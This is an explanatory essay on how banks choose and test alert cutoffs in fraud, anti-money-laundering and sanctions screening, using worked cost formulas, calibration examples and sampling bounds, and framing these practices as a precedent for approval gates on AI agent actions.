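# Alert cutoffs in fraud and anti-money-laundering review as a precedent for approving AI agent actions

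## How does a payment end up in front of a human investigator?

Banks and payment firms run automated checks on the payments and accounts they handle, and pass a small share to staff for review. An alert is a transaction, customer or name match that a monitoring system marks for this review. In some systems, software collects data about an event and uses a model to score how suspicious it is. The event becomes an alert if its score reaches a cutoff, also called a threshold. Many systems instead use scenarios, which are rules that each catch one pattern, such as many cash deposits within a week. The cutoff is then a dollar amount or a count. A first reviewer closes the alert as harmless or opens a case. An investigator then handles the case, which may end in a blocked card, a refused payment, a report to the authorities or no action.

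Companies that deploy AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that works through a task by proposing actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill. An approval gate is the rule or model that decides whether a proposed action runs immediately or waits for a person to approve it. People compare the gate with the alert cutoff because both handle more events than anyone could read, and nearly all of those events are harmless but a few could do real damage. In both, someone has to decide in advance when a person steps in. Banks have the longer record, and *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (Shen and Kurshan, 2020) traces machine learning in payment fraud detection back to the 1990s.

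That record, though, comes from fraud control, money-laundering monitoring and sanctions screening, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. They differ in who bears the loss, how soon anyone learns whether a decision was correct, and what the law punishes.

### Fraud control

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number at an online shop. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes five layers of control for such payments, based on a system their industrial partner uses routinely. The first layer checks the card's status, the balance, the spending limit and the number of attempts, all within a few milliseconds. The second is a set of blocking rules, if-then statements that refuse a payment outright. The real rules are confidential, but a made-up example denies any internet payment on an unsecured website. No person reviews these refusals, and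 each wrong one turns away a genuine customer, so the rules have to raise very few false alarms.

The bank authorizes any payment that passes the earlier checks. The system then adds information about what the cardholder usually spends, how many purchases came earlier that day and where the last one took place. In the third layer, rules that investigators wrote assign a score, for instance 0.95 if the previous purchase happened on another continent less than an hour before. In the fourth, a statistical model trained on past cases estimates the probability of fraud. Investigators form the fifth layer, the only human one. They look at the highest-scoring payments, call the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent.

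According to *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, the first two layers of the system work within milliseconds, the two scoring layers work in near real time, and the investigators work offline. By the time an investigator reviews an alert, the thief may already have the goods. An investigator who confirms the fraud blocks the card and checks its other recent transactions, which prevents further losses but does not stop the payment that raised the alert.

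The scores in the third and fourth layers look alike but mean different things. If a model is well calibrated, its score can be read as a probability, so about 2% of the payments it scores at 2% turn out to be fraud. Investigators choose the 0.95 in the continent rule by judgment, so the share of fraud among payments that match the rule may not be 95%.

Other systems apply a cutoff before the money moves. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, scores each payment from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that payments scoring 75 or more count as high risk by default and are blocked. Payments scoring 65 to 74 count as elevated risk and go through, though businesses on some plans can queue them for manual review. The business remains responsible for any payment it accepts, even one that later proves fraudulent. These fixed cutoffs may not last, because Stripe's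 *Fraud prevention rules* lists the standing rule against high-risk payments as deprecated and directs users to controls with thresholds that move.

*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes the general form of such a system. A model scores the payment, and a set of rules combines that score with facts such as the amount to choose one of three actions: accept, alert or decline. A payment can trigger several rules that contradict each other, so the rules need an order of priority.

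The customer is often the first person to see an alert. In the retail banks that Shen and Kurshan describe, most alerts go to the customer through a mobile app or a message. A fraud specialist takes over when the customer does not respond or the transaction does not qualify for the automated route. If the specialists run out of time, the bank drops the alert or sometimes adds it to a backlog. The specialist mainly gathers evidence. *FAA Framework* (2025), which tests whether language models could take over card-fraud investigations, divides the job into planning, data collection, visualization and analysis. The results of an investigation usually go back into the detection system as new rules or training data.

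A phone call settles the matter less easily when a fraudster has tricked the customer into making the payment. The UK calls this authorized push payment fraud and has lengthened the hold window for it, which is the time a firm has before it must execute or refuse a payment. Since 30 October 2024, a firm with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer may delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) requires an objective factual basis for the suspicion, so an unusual payment alone justifies asking questions but not delaying the payment. The firm must cover any interest and charges that the delay causes the customer.

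Fraud teams find out fairly soon whether they were right. The cardholder confirms or denies making the payment over the phone, and victims of missed frauds dispute the charge once they see it on a statement. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that firms count any other payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a set time, such as a month. Firms therefore record a fraud as genuine if the cardholder never notices it.

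### Money-laundering monitoring

In money laundering, the customer is the suspect, so no victim reports the deposit to the bank. Each transaction may also look ordinary by itself. Banks therefore look for patterns over days or weeks, usually after the money has moved.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people with cash to hide split it into smaller sums to avoid the report. A customer might, for example, deposit $3,000 in cash ten times in 15 days. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual US bank examiners use, gives nearly this pattern as an example of what a filter can look for. It also describes a bank whose filter reacts only to daily cash above $10,000, and that bank could miss this customer.

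The alert concerns the customer's conduct over the whole period, not just one deposit. Reports from employees who notice something odd and law enforcement inquiries can also lead to alerts, which go to the same reviewers. A first reviewer compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the customer. For example, a restaurant takes in cash every night, and an inheritance or house sale can explain a sudden large credit. If the explanation holds, the reviewer closes the alert, and it counts as a false positive at first review. If not, an investigator checks account records and outside sources and recommends whether to file a report. A designated person or a committee makes the final decision, and the bank documents the reasons even when it decides not to file.

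That report is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which US banks file with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. Other countries have equivalents. The current rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that somebody arranged the transaction to evade reporting rules. The bank must also report a transaction of that size if it makes no sense for the customer and the bank has looked into it and found no reasonable explanation.

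A bank has 30 calendar days to file a suspicious activity report after it first detects facts that may require one, or 60 if it has no suspect. Under FFIEC guidance, that period starts only when a review concludes that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert is generated, so an alert can wait in a queue without starting the deadline. Examiners still expect the bank to finish the review within a reasonable time.

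The bank may not tell the customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it may still discuss the transactions with them. US regulators restated this distinction in a joint statement of September 2, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, lists the purpose of a transaction and the source of funds among the permitted topics. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other agencies also clarified that the rules do not require a separate review of the customer after a filing, although such reviews had come to seem mandatory.

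From there the matter is up to law enforcement, because a bank doesn't have to establish that a crime took place. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, surveyed staff at six federal agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). More than 72% had used SARs or other Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, though that figure doesn't show how many of the reported customers had done anything wrong.

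A bank may never learn whether a payment it flagged was money laundering. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems*, a consultancy paper on German banks, argues that no clear line separates suspicious transactions from ordinary ones, and that nothing comparable to a genetic test can settle a doubtful case. Banks commonly measure how many of their alerts were worthwhile by counting those that led to a SAR, but a SAR records the bank's own judgment. A fraud team, by contrast, can check its judgment against what the cardholder says.

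### Sanctions screening

Governments publish lists of people, companies and other parties that firms may not deal with, or may deal with only within limits. In sanctions screening, a bank compares names and other details in its records with these lists. *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, published by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes customer screening from transaction screening. Banks screen customers when a relationship begins and at intervals afterwards. They screen transactions before committing to move the funds, while they can still avoid a violation.

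In a lecture, Osterrieder (2026) follows an invented $4,200 wire transfer through such a system. The software first normalizes the payee's name by stripping accents, expanding initials and converting other alphabets. It then applies fuzzy matching, which also finds names that are spelled or sound slightly different, and returns a score of 87% against an entry on the list. The bank holds the payment while an analyst compares the payee's date of birth, nationality and passport with the entry. The analyst finds that the payee is a different person and releases the money. The wire leaves three days late, and the customer receives no compensation.

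The 87% measures how similar two pieces of text are, not how likely the payee is to be the listed person. A common name can score very high and still be harmless nearly every time. The Wolfsberg Group considers the payment's amount and date, which a fraud model would use, irrelevant to screening.

The analyst only has to decide whether this is the person on the list, and a date of birth may settle that at once. If the match is true and the sanctions prohibit the payment, the bank must not let it through. Sanctions rules impose strict liability, so a firm is liable for a violation even if it didn't know about it and wasn't careless. In money-laundering supervision, by contrast, FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and directs examiners mainly to the quality of the bank's process.

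### Why most alerts are false even with a good detector

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent and that the system flags 80 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate payments, or about 5,000. Investigators receive about 5,080 alerts.

Recall is the share of truly bad events that become alerts, here 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that are truly bad, here 80 out of 5,080, or 1.6%, so an investigator finds about one fraud in every 64 alerts. The other 5,000 alerts are false positives, which review closes as harmless. With real data, it matters which stage of review closed them, because an alert can be escalated after a first review and still prove harmless in a full investigation.

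The detector is nevertheless a good one. Before screening, one payment in 10,000 was fraudulent. Among the alerts the figure is about 160 times as high, and among the payments that raised no alert it has fallen to roughly one in 50,000. Precision stays low because the harmless payments outnumber the fraudulent ones by 9,999 to 1, and even a small error rate on so large a group produces thousands of alerts. In symbols, if p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the recall and f the share of harmless payments that the system flags, then

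precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so better recall hardly raises precision. A system that caught all 100 frauds and still flagged 0.5% of harmless payments would have a precision of 2.0%. For half of its alerts to be genuine while it still caught 80 frauds, the system could flag only 80 harmless payments, or about one in 12,500 instead of the current one in 200.

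The same detector will have a different precision if the fraud rate changes. The card data that Shen and Kurshan used for their experiments had a fraud rate of 1.63%, which would mean 16,300 frauds in a million payments. The system would catch 13,040 of them and flag about 4,900 harmless payments, almost the same number of false alerts as before, but its precision would be 73%. A precision figure is therefore little use for judging a detector unless the fraud rate is given with it.

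Moving the cutoff improves either precision or recall and worsens the other. Stripe describes the two as inversely related and advises its users to test a blocking threshold on their own past data before adopting it. In the example, suppose that a higher cutoff flags only 0.1% of harmless payments but catches 60 frauds instead of 80. The queue shrinks from 5,080 alerts to about 1,060 and precision rises to 5.7%, but the number of missed frauds doubles from 20 to 40. Whether 4,020 fewer reviews are worth missing 20 more frauds depends on the cost of a review and the cost of a fraud.

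## Where should the cutoff sit when the cost of each error is known?

Suppose that a review costs $10, the average fraud is $500, and reviewing a fraud saves 90% of the money. In the example above, the higher cutoff avoids $40,200 in review costs and gives up $9,000 in savings on the 20 extra frauds it misses, so the bank should raise the cutoff. It should keep the lower cutoff if the average fraud is above about $2,230.

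A bank that knows its costs can find the cheapest decision for each payment separately. It estimates how likely each outcome is, works out what each decision would cost on average, and chooses the cheapest. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle, and later fraud research builds on it.

### Blocking a payment

Start with a system that can only pass or block. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of blocking a genuine payment and C_FN the cost of passing a fraudulent one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and passing costs p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when the second figure exceeds the first, which rearranges to

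p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If turning away a genuine customer costs $20 and a missed fraud costs $180, the bank should block every payment with a fraud probability above 10%, even though about nine in ten payments just above that cutoff are genuine. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so $2 and $18 would give the same cutoff.

Correct decisions often cost or earn something too. A shop, for instance, earns a margin on a genuine sale. If C_TN is the cost of passing a genuine payment and C_TP the cost of blocking a fraudulent one, with gains counted as negative costs, the same steps give

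p > (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP).

Elkan warns that all four costs must be measured from the same baseline. A published dataset on German loans came with a table that set the cost at 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan keeps the same money whoever the applicant was, so the two refusals must cost the same. The table counts the lost profit on a good customer as a cost but leaves out that profit when the bank lends to one.

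### Sending a payment to review

A review costs the same whether or not the payment turns out to be bad, which changes the formula. Let c be the cost of a review, L the loss if a fraud goes through, and r the share of that loss that review saves. Review lowers the expected loss by p × r × L, so a payment deserves review when

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L).

The general formula gives the same result if C_FP is c, C_TN is zero, C_FN is L, and C_TP is c plus the part of the loss that review fails to save.

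With c = $10 and r = 0.9, a $500 payment is worth reviewing if its fraud probability is above 2.2%, and a $20,000 payment if it is above 0.06%. A payment under about $11 is never worth reviewing, because even if it were certain to be fraudulent, the review would save less than the $10 it costs.

Using one score cutoff for all amounts therefore wastes money on some reviews and skips others that would save money. Suppose the bank reviews every payment with a fraud probability above 1%. It spends $10 reviewing a $100 payment with a probability of 2%, where review saves $1.80 on average. It also approves a $20,000 payment with a probability of 0.5% without review, though review would have saved $90 on average. The bank can still use a single cutoff if it applies it to the expected loss, p × L, instead of the score. That cutoff is c / r, or about $11 in this example. This assumes the bank has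 enough staff to do every review that saves more than it costs. A bank short of investigators has to set the cutoff higher.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses the same rule with r = 1, so the cutoff is the review cost divided by the transfer amount. In its example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Passing it costs €100 on average and acting on it costs €10, so the bank should act even though the transfer is probably genuine. The paper calls this blocking, but the €10 covers only investigating and contacting the cardholder. A bank that refused the transfer outright would also have to count the harm to a genuine customer, and Höppner and colleagues note that their method can include that cost.

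### Pass, review or block

Many systems can do all three. Let B be the cost of blocking a genuine payment. Passing costs p × L on average, review costs c + p × (1 − r) × L, and blocking costs (1 − p) × B. The review cutoff stays at c / (r × L), and blocking becomes cheaper than review when

p > (B − c) / (B + (1 − r) × L).

For B, take the illustrative figures in Elkan's card example, where refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance and forgoes a gain of 2% of the amount. With c and r as before, the cheapest decisions are:

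| Payment | Pass | Review | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | below about 50% | never | above about 50% |
| $500 | below 2.2% | 2.2% to 25% | above 25% |
| $20,000 | below 0.06% | 0.06% to 17% | above 17% |

The review cutoff falls by a factor of 40 from the $500 payment to the $20,000 one, but the blocking cutoff falls only from 25% to 17%, because a wrong block costs more on a large payment while a review costs $10 on either. Review is never the cheapest option for the $20 payment, because whenever fraud is likely enough to justify a $10 review, blocking the payment costs less.

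The middle band also depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. If review saved only half the loss, the bank should review the $500 payment between 4% and 7% and block it above that. In practice, r varies by analyst and case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, use past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. Their system then leaves the case to the model or assigns it to an analyst, within each analyst's workload limit. It lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in fraud tests, but the nine analysts in each team were simulated because large datasets with several human verdicts per case are scarce.

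### Who bears the loss

L is the loss to whoever sets the cutoff, which can be much smaller than the loss to the victim. When a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, a chargeback reverses it. In an online sale, the loss often falls on the shop, which has already shipped the goods. In Elkan's example, the bank is liable for the full amount. A payment made with the same stolen card can therefore be worth reviewing at one firm and not at the other.

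Reimbursement rules for bank transfers work the same way. The UK rules that took effect on 7 October 2024 require payment firms to reimburse most consumers tricked by a fraudster into making a transfer. They cap reimbursement at £85,000 per claim and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms. For a £5,000 transfer, a £10 review and r = 0.9, a sending bank that bears the whole loss should review when the probability of fraud is above 0.22%, and one that bears half should review above 0.44%. If the bank bears none of the loss, no review pays for itself. Above the £85,000 limit, the bank's loss stops growing, so its cutoff stops falling even though the customer has more to lose. The split also gives the receiving bank a financial reason to watch for accounts that collect the proceeds.

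A shop loses less than the price on the label. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in production at Amazon that decides whether to pass or investigate an order. They usually set the loss on a missed fraud at the price minus the profit margin. They also include friction, meaning the future business that the shop loses, or the coupon it hands out, when it investigates an honest customer. If v is the price, m the margin, d the share of the price lost to a missed fraud and f the friction cost, their system passes an order when

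p < (c + f + v × m) / (v × (m + d) + f).

With a $10 investigation, $20 of friction and a 10% margin, the cutoff is about 15% for a $500 order and 10% for a $20,000 order, far above the 0.06% in the table. Friction explains little of the gap, which arises mostly because the calculation counts no profit from honest orders that are investigated, as if the investigation ended the sale. If those orders went through afterwards, the cutoff for the $20,000 order would be about 0.17%. The right figure depends on how many investigated customers still complete their purchase, which a shop can measure. Butler and colleagues' accounting does avoid a rule that holds nearly every expensive order for an investigator, as they intended.

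Analyst time is the easiest of these costs to measure. The cost of wrongly declining a customer is one of the hardest, because the customer may pay with another card and not come back. Researchers mostly assume a figure for this cost or leave it out.

The right cutoff also depends on when the review happens. The formula treats r × L as a share of the payment under review, which makes sense if the bank can still stop that payment. But in the card system described earlier, investigators work after authorization, so confirming a fraud only prevents later purchases on the same card. If a thief tries a stolen card on a $5 purchase before spending $2,000, reviewing the $5 payment could save $2,000, but a cutoff based only on the $5 would leave out that saving.

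### A test on real card losses

In *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (2013), Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues tested costs that vary with the transaction amount, using 750,000 transactions from a large European card processor. Each alert cost €2.50, and each missed fraud cost its full amount. The transactions were from 2012, and 0.467% were fraudulent. The researchers trained models on data from January to October and tested them on 125,000 transactions from November and December, including 600 frauds that cost €148,562 in total.

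Earlier researchers had set the cost of every missed fraud at 100 times the cost of an alert. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues compared several ways of turning a model's score into a decision. The table gives the total cost in the test months, including the cost of alerts, for two of their models. The logistic regression combines the features of a payment in one weighted sum, and the random forest combines many decision trees.

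| Decision rule | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert above 50% | €59,157 | €47,669 |
| One cutoff tuned on past costs | €87,127 | €45,504 |
| Same cost for every missed fraud | €95,190 | €67,977 |
| Cost equal to the amount, raw scores | €45,472 | €58,165 |
| Cost equal to the amount, corrected scores | €48,915 | €36,634 |

The lowest cost, €36,634, is 23% below the random forest's cost with the ordinary 50% cutoff. The rule that achieved it caught almost 25% fewer frauds than the tuned cutoff but saved €8,870 more, because the frauds it caught were larger. These savings are probably too high, since the calculation assumes that every alert on a fraud saves the whole amount and that honest customers don't mind the call.

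Amount-based costs should have helped both models, but the fourth row shows that with raw scores they made the random forest €10,496 more expensive than the 50% cutoff did. This happened because of how the researchers had prepared the training data.

### Why the score has to be a probability

The rule compares p with a ratio of costs, so p has to be a real probability. A score that only ranks payments correctly is enough to pick the 1,000 most suspicious, but not to decide whether the thousandth is worth $10 of a reviewer's time. If the score is ten times too high, the bank reviews payments with as little as a tenth of the expected loss needed to justify a review.

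Fraud is so rare that many researchers rebalance the training data by discarding most of the genuine payments. The models in the table were trained on 2,900 frauds and an equal number of genuine payments, about one in 215 of the 622,100 available. Suppose a model trained on this sample gives a payment a 90% chance of being fraud, meaning that payments with that score in the sample include nine frauds for every genuine one. In real traffic, about 215 genuine payments would get that score for the same nine frauds, so the true probability is about 4%.

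The damage is worse at low scores. If reviewing a €250 payment costs €2.50, the cutoff is 1%. A payment that the rebalanced model scores at 1% has a true fraud probability of about one in 21,000, so the €2.50 review prevents about one cent of loss on average.

Elkan proved a formula that undoes the distortion. If b is the share of fraud in the training sample, b′ the share in real traffic and p the model's score, the corrected probability is

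p′ = b′ × (p − p × b) / (b − p × b + b′ × p − b × b′).

The formula assumes that fraudulent payments look the same in the sample as in real traffic, that genuine ones do too, and that only their proportions differ. When Correa Bahnsen and colleagues adjusted their scores for the change in proportions, the random forest's cost fell from €58,165 to €36,634, but the logistic regression's rose slightly, from €45,472 to €48,915. The adjustment removes the error that rebalancing introduced, but not any other errors a model may have.

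Rebalancing the training examples shifts the effective cutoff of a learning method that always decides at 50%, and Elkan worked out how many genuine examples to keep for any desired cutoff. But this builds the same cutoff into the model for payments of every size, and a bank that then applies a cost-based cutoff counts the costs twice. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and using the costs only when making the decision.

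Later results are consistent with that advice. Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2014), in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities*, found that cost-based decisions worked significantly better with models trained on the full data than with those trained on a reduced sample. They also reported that the card processor was building the method into its system.

Very low cutoffs are hard to check even with a sound model. Among 10,000 payments that each have a 0.06% probability of fraud, a bank should expect six frauds but could easily see three or nine by chance. It would need a long record of large payments to know whether its scores can be trusted near the cutoff for a $20,000 payment. A model can also be calibrated over all payments and still be wrong about the large ones, which are few but account for much of the money.

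### Should the model learn the costs too?

Error costs might be useful in training the model as well as in setting the cutoff. Höppner and colleagues trained models to minimize expected cost instead of statistical error, then applied the same amount-dependent cutoff to these and to ordinary models. On 31,763 transactions from a large bank, the cost-trained logistic regression saved an average of €0.62 more per transfer than the ordinary version, and cost-trained boosted trees saved €3.25 more than ordinary boosted trees. The cost-trained logistic regression had the highest savings of all the models but the worst F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and recall and ignores amounts. Höppner and colleagues point out that these savings add up for a bank with 100,000 transactions a day. However, 1.6% of the transactions in their sample were fraudulent, and the gain per transfer would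 probably be much smaller in ordinary traffic, where fraud is rarer.

Training a model on the costs of errors also brought only a small gain in *From Prediction to Decision* (Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at U.S. Bank. The study used 24.4 million simulated card transactions and a model built like a small language model, which reads a customer's payments as a sequence. About 0.11% of the test customers' payments were fraudulent. Applying a cutoff that varied with the payment amount to the ordinary model's probabilities closed 70% of the gap to perfect decisions. Further training on the costs raised this to 76%, an improvement that was worth about $12 per 1,000 payments and appeared in all ten runs. Common ways of handling the rarity of fraud, such as giving fraud cases extra weight or repeating them in the training data, made the model intervene far too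 often.

Golgoon and colleagues' cost table raises the baseline question again. It counts a stopped fraud as a gain of the full stake and a missed fraud as a loss of the same stake, so the difference between the two is twice what the thief could take. That could be right if stopping one fraud prevents another of equal size. Otherwise the cutoff is too low. For the largest payments it is about 5%, but counting the stake once would raise it to about 9%. They varied the costs to check that their comparison of methods did not depend on one set of costs, but a bank that copied the table would block more genuine customers than it should.

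Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, separated the two uses of the amount more directly. Wu trained one set of models with more weight on larger frauds, keeping the total weight on fraud fixed. In another test, Wu trained an ordinary model and then multiplied each score by the payment's amount. The second approach is another form of the review rule, because ranking payments by p × L and stopping at a fixed value selects those with the largest expected loss.

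On real online payments from the company Vesta, when only 1% of transactions could be flagged, the ordinary model caught 18.8% of the fraudulent money. Weighting transactions by amount during training gave 18.0%, no real improvement. Ranking transactions by fraud score multiplied by amount after training raised the share to 38.4%. Wu does not call this ranking cost-optimal because the scores were not calibrated.

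Catching the extra money meant flagging more large purchases by genuine customers. Genuine payments made up 11% of the flagged money under the ordinary ranking and 67% after the multiplication. Multiplying by the square root of the amount, a compromise, still caught 33.5% of the fraudulent money and ranked frauds above genuine payments much more reliably. A bank that counted the cost of friction for genuine customers could work out how heavily to weight the amount.

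## How do banks set and test cutoffs when the harm cannot be priced?

The cost formulas need L, the loss when a bad payment goes through. A fraud team can take L from a customer's claim. An anti-money-laundering team can't, because a bank that takes in a drug dealer's cash usually loses nothing and may earn a fee, while the harm falls on the public. US law reflects this mismatch by requiring the Treasury to consider that firms spend their own money on compliance for "a public and private benefit," as FinCEN (2026) notes in a proposed rule.

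The fine a bank would face for poor monitoring is hard to use as L because, as Deloitte points out, no schedule ties a fine to a given number of misses. Without knowing the cost of a miss, banks can't draw up a table of losses, and they usually choose cutoffs subjectively and informally.

The probability p is no easier to estimate, because a bank rarely learns what happens to the suspicious activity reports (SARs) it files. Banks and other financial firms filed more than 2.3 million SARs in 2019. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how often SARs contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied these statistics. Most agencies don't record how they use SARs, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback. Banks therefore usually call an alert "productive" if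 it led to a SAR.

Any cutoff still implies a limit on what the bank will pay for one more report. If a review costs $50 and one in 100 events just below the cutoff would lead to a suspicious activity report, a bank that leaves the cutoff where it is has declined to pay $5,000 for one more report. Calculating this figure for each scenario would show whether the bank pays far more for a report in one scenario than in another, but not how much harm a report prevents.

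### From past activity to a first cutoff

To set a cutoff for a scenario that alerts on the total cash a customer deposits in a month, a bank first divides its customers into segments, which are groups whose ordinary behavior is similar. A single cutoff of $9,000 might flag most restaurants every month. If the bank raised it to $60,000 to suit them, an office worker could deposit $59,000 without an alert.

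FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US examiners' manual, advises banks to base their criteria on what is reasonable and expected for each type of account, and warns against relying only on a customer's own history. For example, a check-cashing business normally withdraws cash to pay its customers, so large cash deposits are odd even if the business has always made them. A bank would miss this if it compared the business only with its own past and not with other check cashers.

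Very small segments cause a different problem. In a segment of 200 customers, the top 0.5% is one person, so the cutoff would depend on whatever that person deposited.

Next, the bank looks at how past activity is distributed within each segment and sets a starting cutoff at a high percentile. Suppose 100,000 personal customers deposit cash, which gives 1.2 million monthly totals in a year, and 0.5% of those totals are $9,000 or more. A $9,000 cutoff would have produced 6,000 alerts that year.

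A percentile cutoff only identifies rare values. The largest 0.5% of deposits could all be legitimate, while a launderer who deposits $6,000 a month never triggers an alert. If the bank resets the cutoff to the same percentile each year, it will also get about the same number of alerts however much laundering there is. If launderers became common in a segment, their deposits would push the cutoff up. The bank therefore needs to test the starting value against actual cases.

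### Testing on both sides of the line

In below-the-line testing, the bank picks a trial cutoff below the real one, say $7,000 instead of $9,000, and investigators review a sample of the events that fall between the two. If any of them deserve a SAR, the bank has a reason to lower the real cutoff. Above-the-line testing uses alerts the bank already has. If none of the alerts between $9,000 and $10,000 led to a SAR, the bank might raise the cutoff to $10,000 to avoid reviewing similar events in the future. This test takes less work because investigators have already closed most of the alerts involved.

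Deloitte warns that the wish to keep costs low can influence how people judge the extra cases from below the cutoff, since a lower cutoff requires more analysts. U.S. Bank, for example, stopped its below-the-line tests after they turned up many reportable cases. To reduce this pressure, a bank can mix cases from both sides of the cutoff and have investigators judge them without being told which side each came from. This blinding is imperfect, because an investigator who knows the cutoff is $9,000 can see that an $8,200 deposit falls below it.

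Suppose 10,000 monthly totals fall between $7,000 and $9,000, and investigators find six reportable cases in a random sample of 300. That is 2%, or about 200 of the 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430. Lowering the cutoff to $7,000 would add 10,000 reviews a year, or about 50 for each extra report. If all six cases involved students with little declared income, the bank could instead create a separate segment for students, which would catch similar cases with far fewer new alerts.

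Scenarios also overlap, so another rule may already have caught a customer whom the cash rule missed. The bank should check for other alerts before it counts a miss. It can also make the opposite mistake and raise two cutoffs in the same year because each rule seemed to catch what the other would miss. Deloitte therefore advises against adjusting rules in isolation. Banks usually repeat the exercise once a year and when their policy on risk changes.

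A bank has to document changes to its cutoffs. FFIEC expects the compliance officer or senior management to approve most changes, and managers to be able to explain why each cutoff suits the bank's risks. New York's rules impose similar duties. Firms must document their scenarios, with the assumptions and cutoffs behind them, and keep analyzing whether they are still relevant (Recor, 2021, *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations*). According to Deloitte, outside reviewers in Germany may treat poor documentation as a breach in itself, which is one reason banks there rarely let machine learning set cutoffs.

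The last step is independent validation. People who did not build the system check that its programming works as described, that it detects suspicious activity, and that managers follow the bank's policies.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose instead that investigators find nothing reportable among the 300 events. It would be tempting to conclude that the band is clean. If a share q of the events in the band are reportable, the chance that a random sample of n events contains none of them is

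(1 − q)^n.

Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the upper 95% bound, the largest share that the sample leaves reasonably possible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n.

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%, so a band of 10,000 events could still contain about 100 reportable cases even though the investigators found none in their sample.

| Events reviewed, none reportable | Upper 95% bound | Misses that could remain among 10,000 |
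|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 30 |

The band may well contain no reportable cases, but if it contained 50, a sample of 300 would miss all of them 22% of the time. Investigators would have to review about 2,600 of the 10,000 events to lower the upper bound to 10 cases.

How much 100 possible misses matter depends on how many cases the scenario catches. If 5% of its 6,000 alerts lead to a SAR, the bank files 300 reports a year from it. If the band below held another 100 cases, recall would be at most 75%, since there may be more cases below $7,000. If the scenario produced 5,000 reports a year, the same 100 misses would hardly change its recall. A bank should therefore base the sample size on the number of misses it is willing to accept. A fixed sample of 50 per scenario, whatever the size of the band,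 gives very uneven protection.

A bank with ten scenarios and four segments has 40 bands to test, and sampling 300 events from each would require 12,000 reviews. Spreading one sample of 300 over all 40 bands leaves seven or eight events in each. Eight clean reviews rule out only a rate above 31%, so such a sample can support a conclusion about the bands as a whole but almost none about a particular cutoff. Testing many bands also produces some clean samples by chance. If each of the 40 bands contained 100 reportable cases, about two of the 300-event samples would contain none of them.

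Banks can save some work by pooling results over time. Three clean samples of 300 from successive years lower the bound to about 0.33%, provided that customers and criminals behaved much the same throughout. That assumption matters most for launderers but is least reliable for them, because they can change how they deposit money if they learn of a cutoff.

All of these figures require a random sample from the whole band. A sample that analysts pick by hand may find more cases, but it can't be used to put an upper limit on how many remain. Any sample covers only the band it came from, and the example leaves everything under $7,000 untested.

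### When investigators are the only measure of truth

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognize every reportable case they see. If they recognize only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with a rate as high as about 2%, or 200 cases in the band instead of 100. A larger sample can't correct this, because the same investigators would miss the same kinds of cases.

The FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment." It tells examiners not to criticize a bank that followed its process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. That is a sensible way to supervise banks, but it means a "not reportable" label can be wrong even when nobody broke a rule. The label can also be wrong because investigators work mainly with their own bank's records, and an account that looks ordinary there may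 be part of a scheme that runs through several banks.

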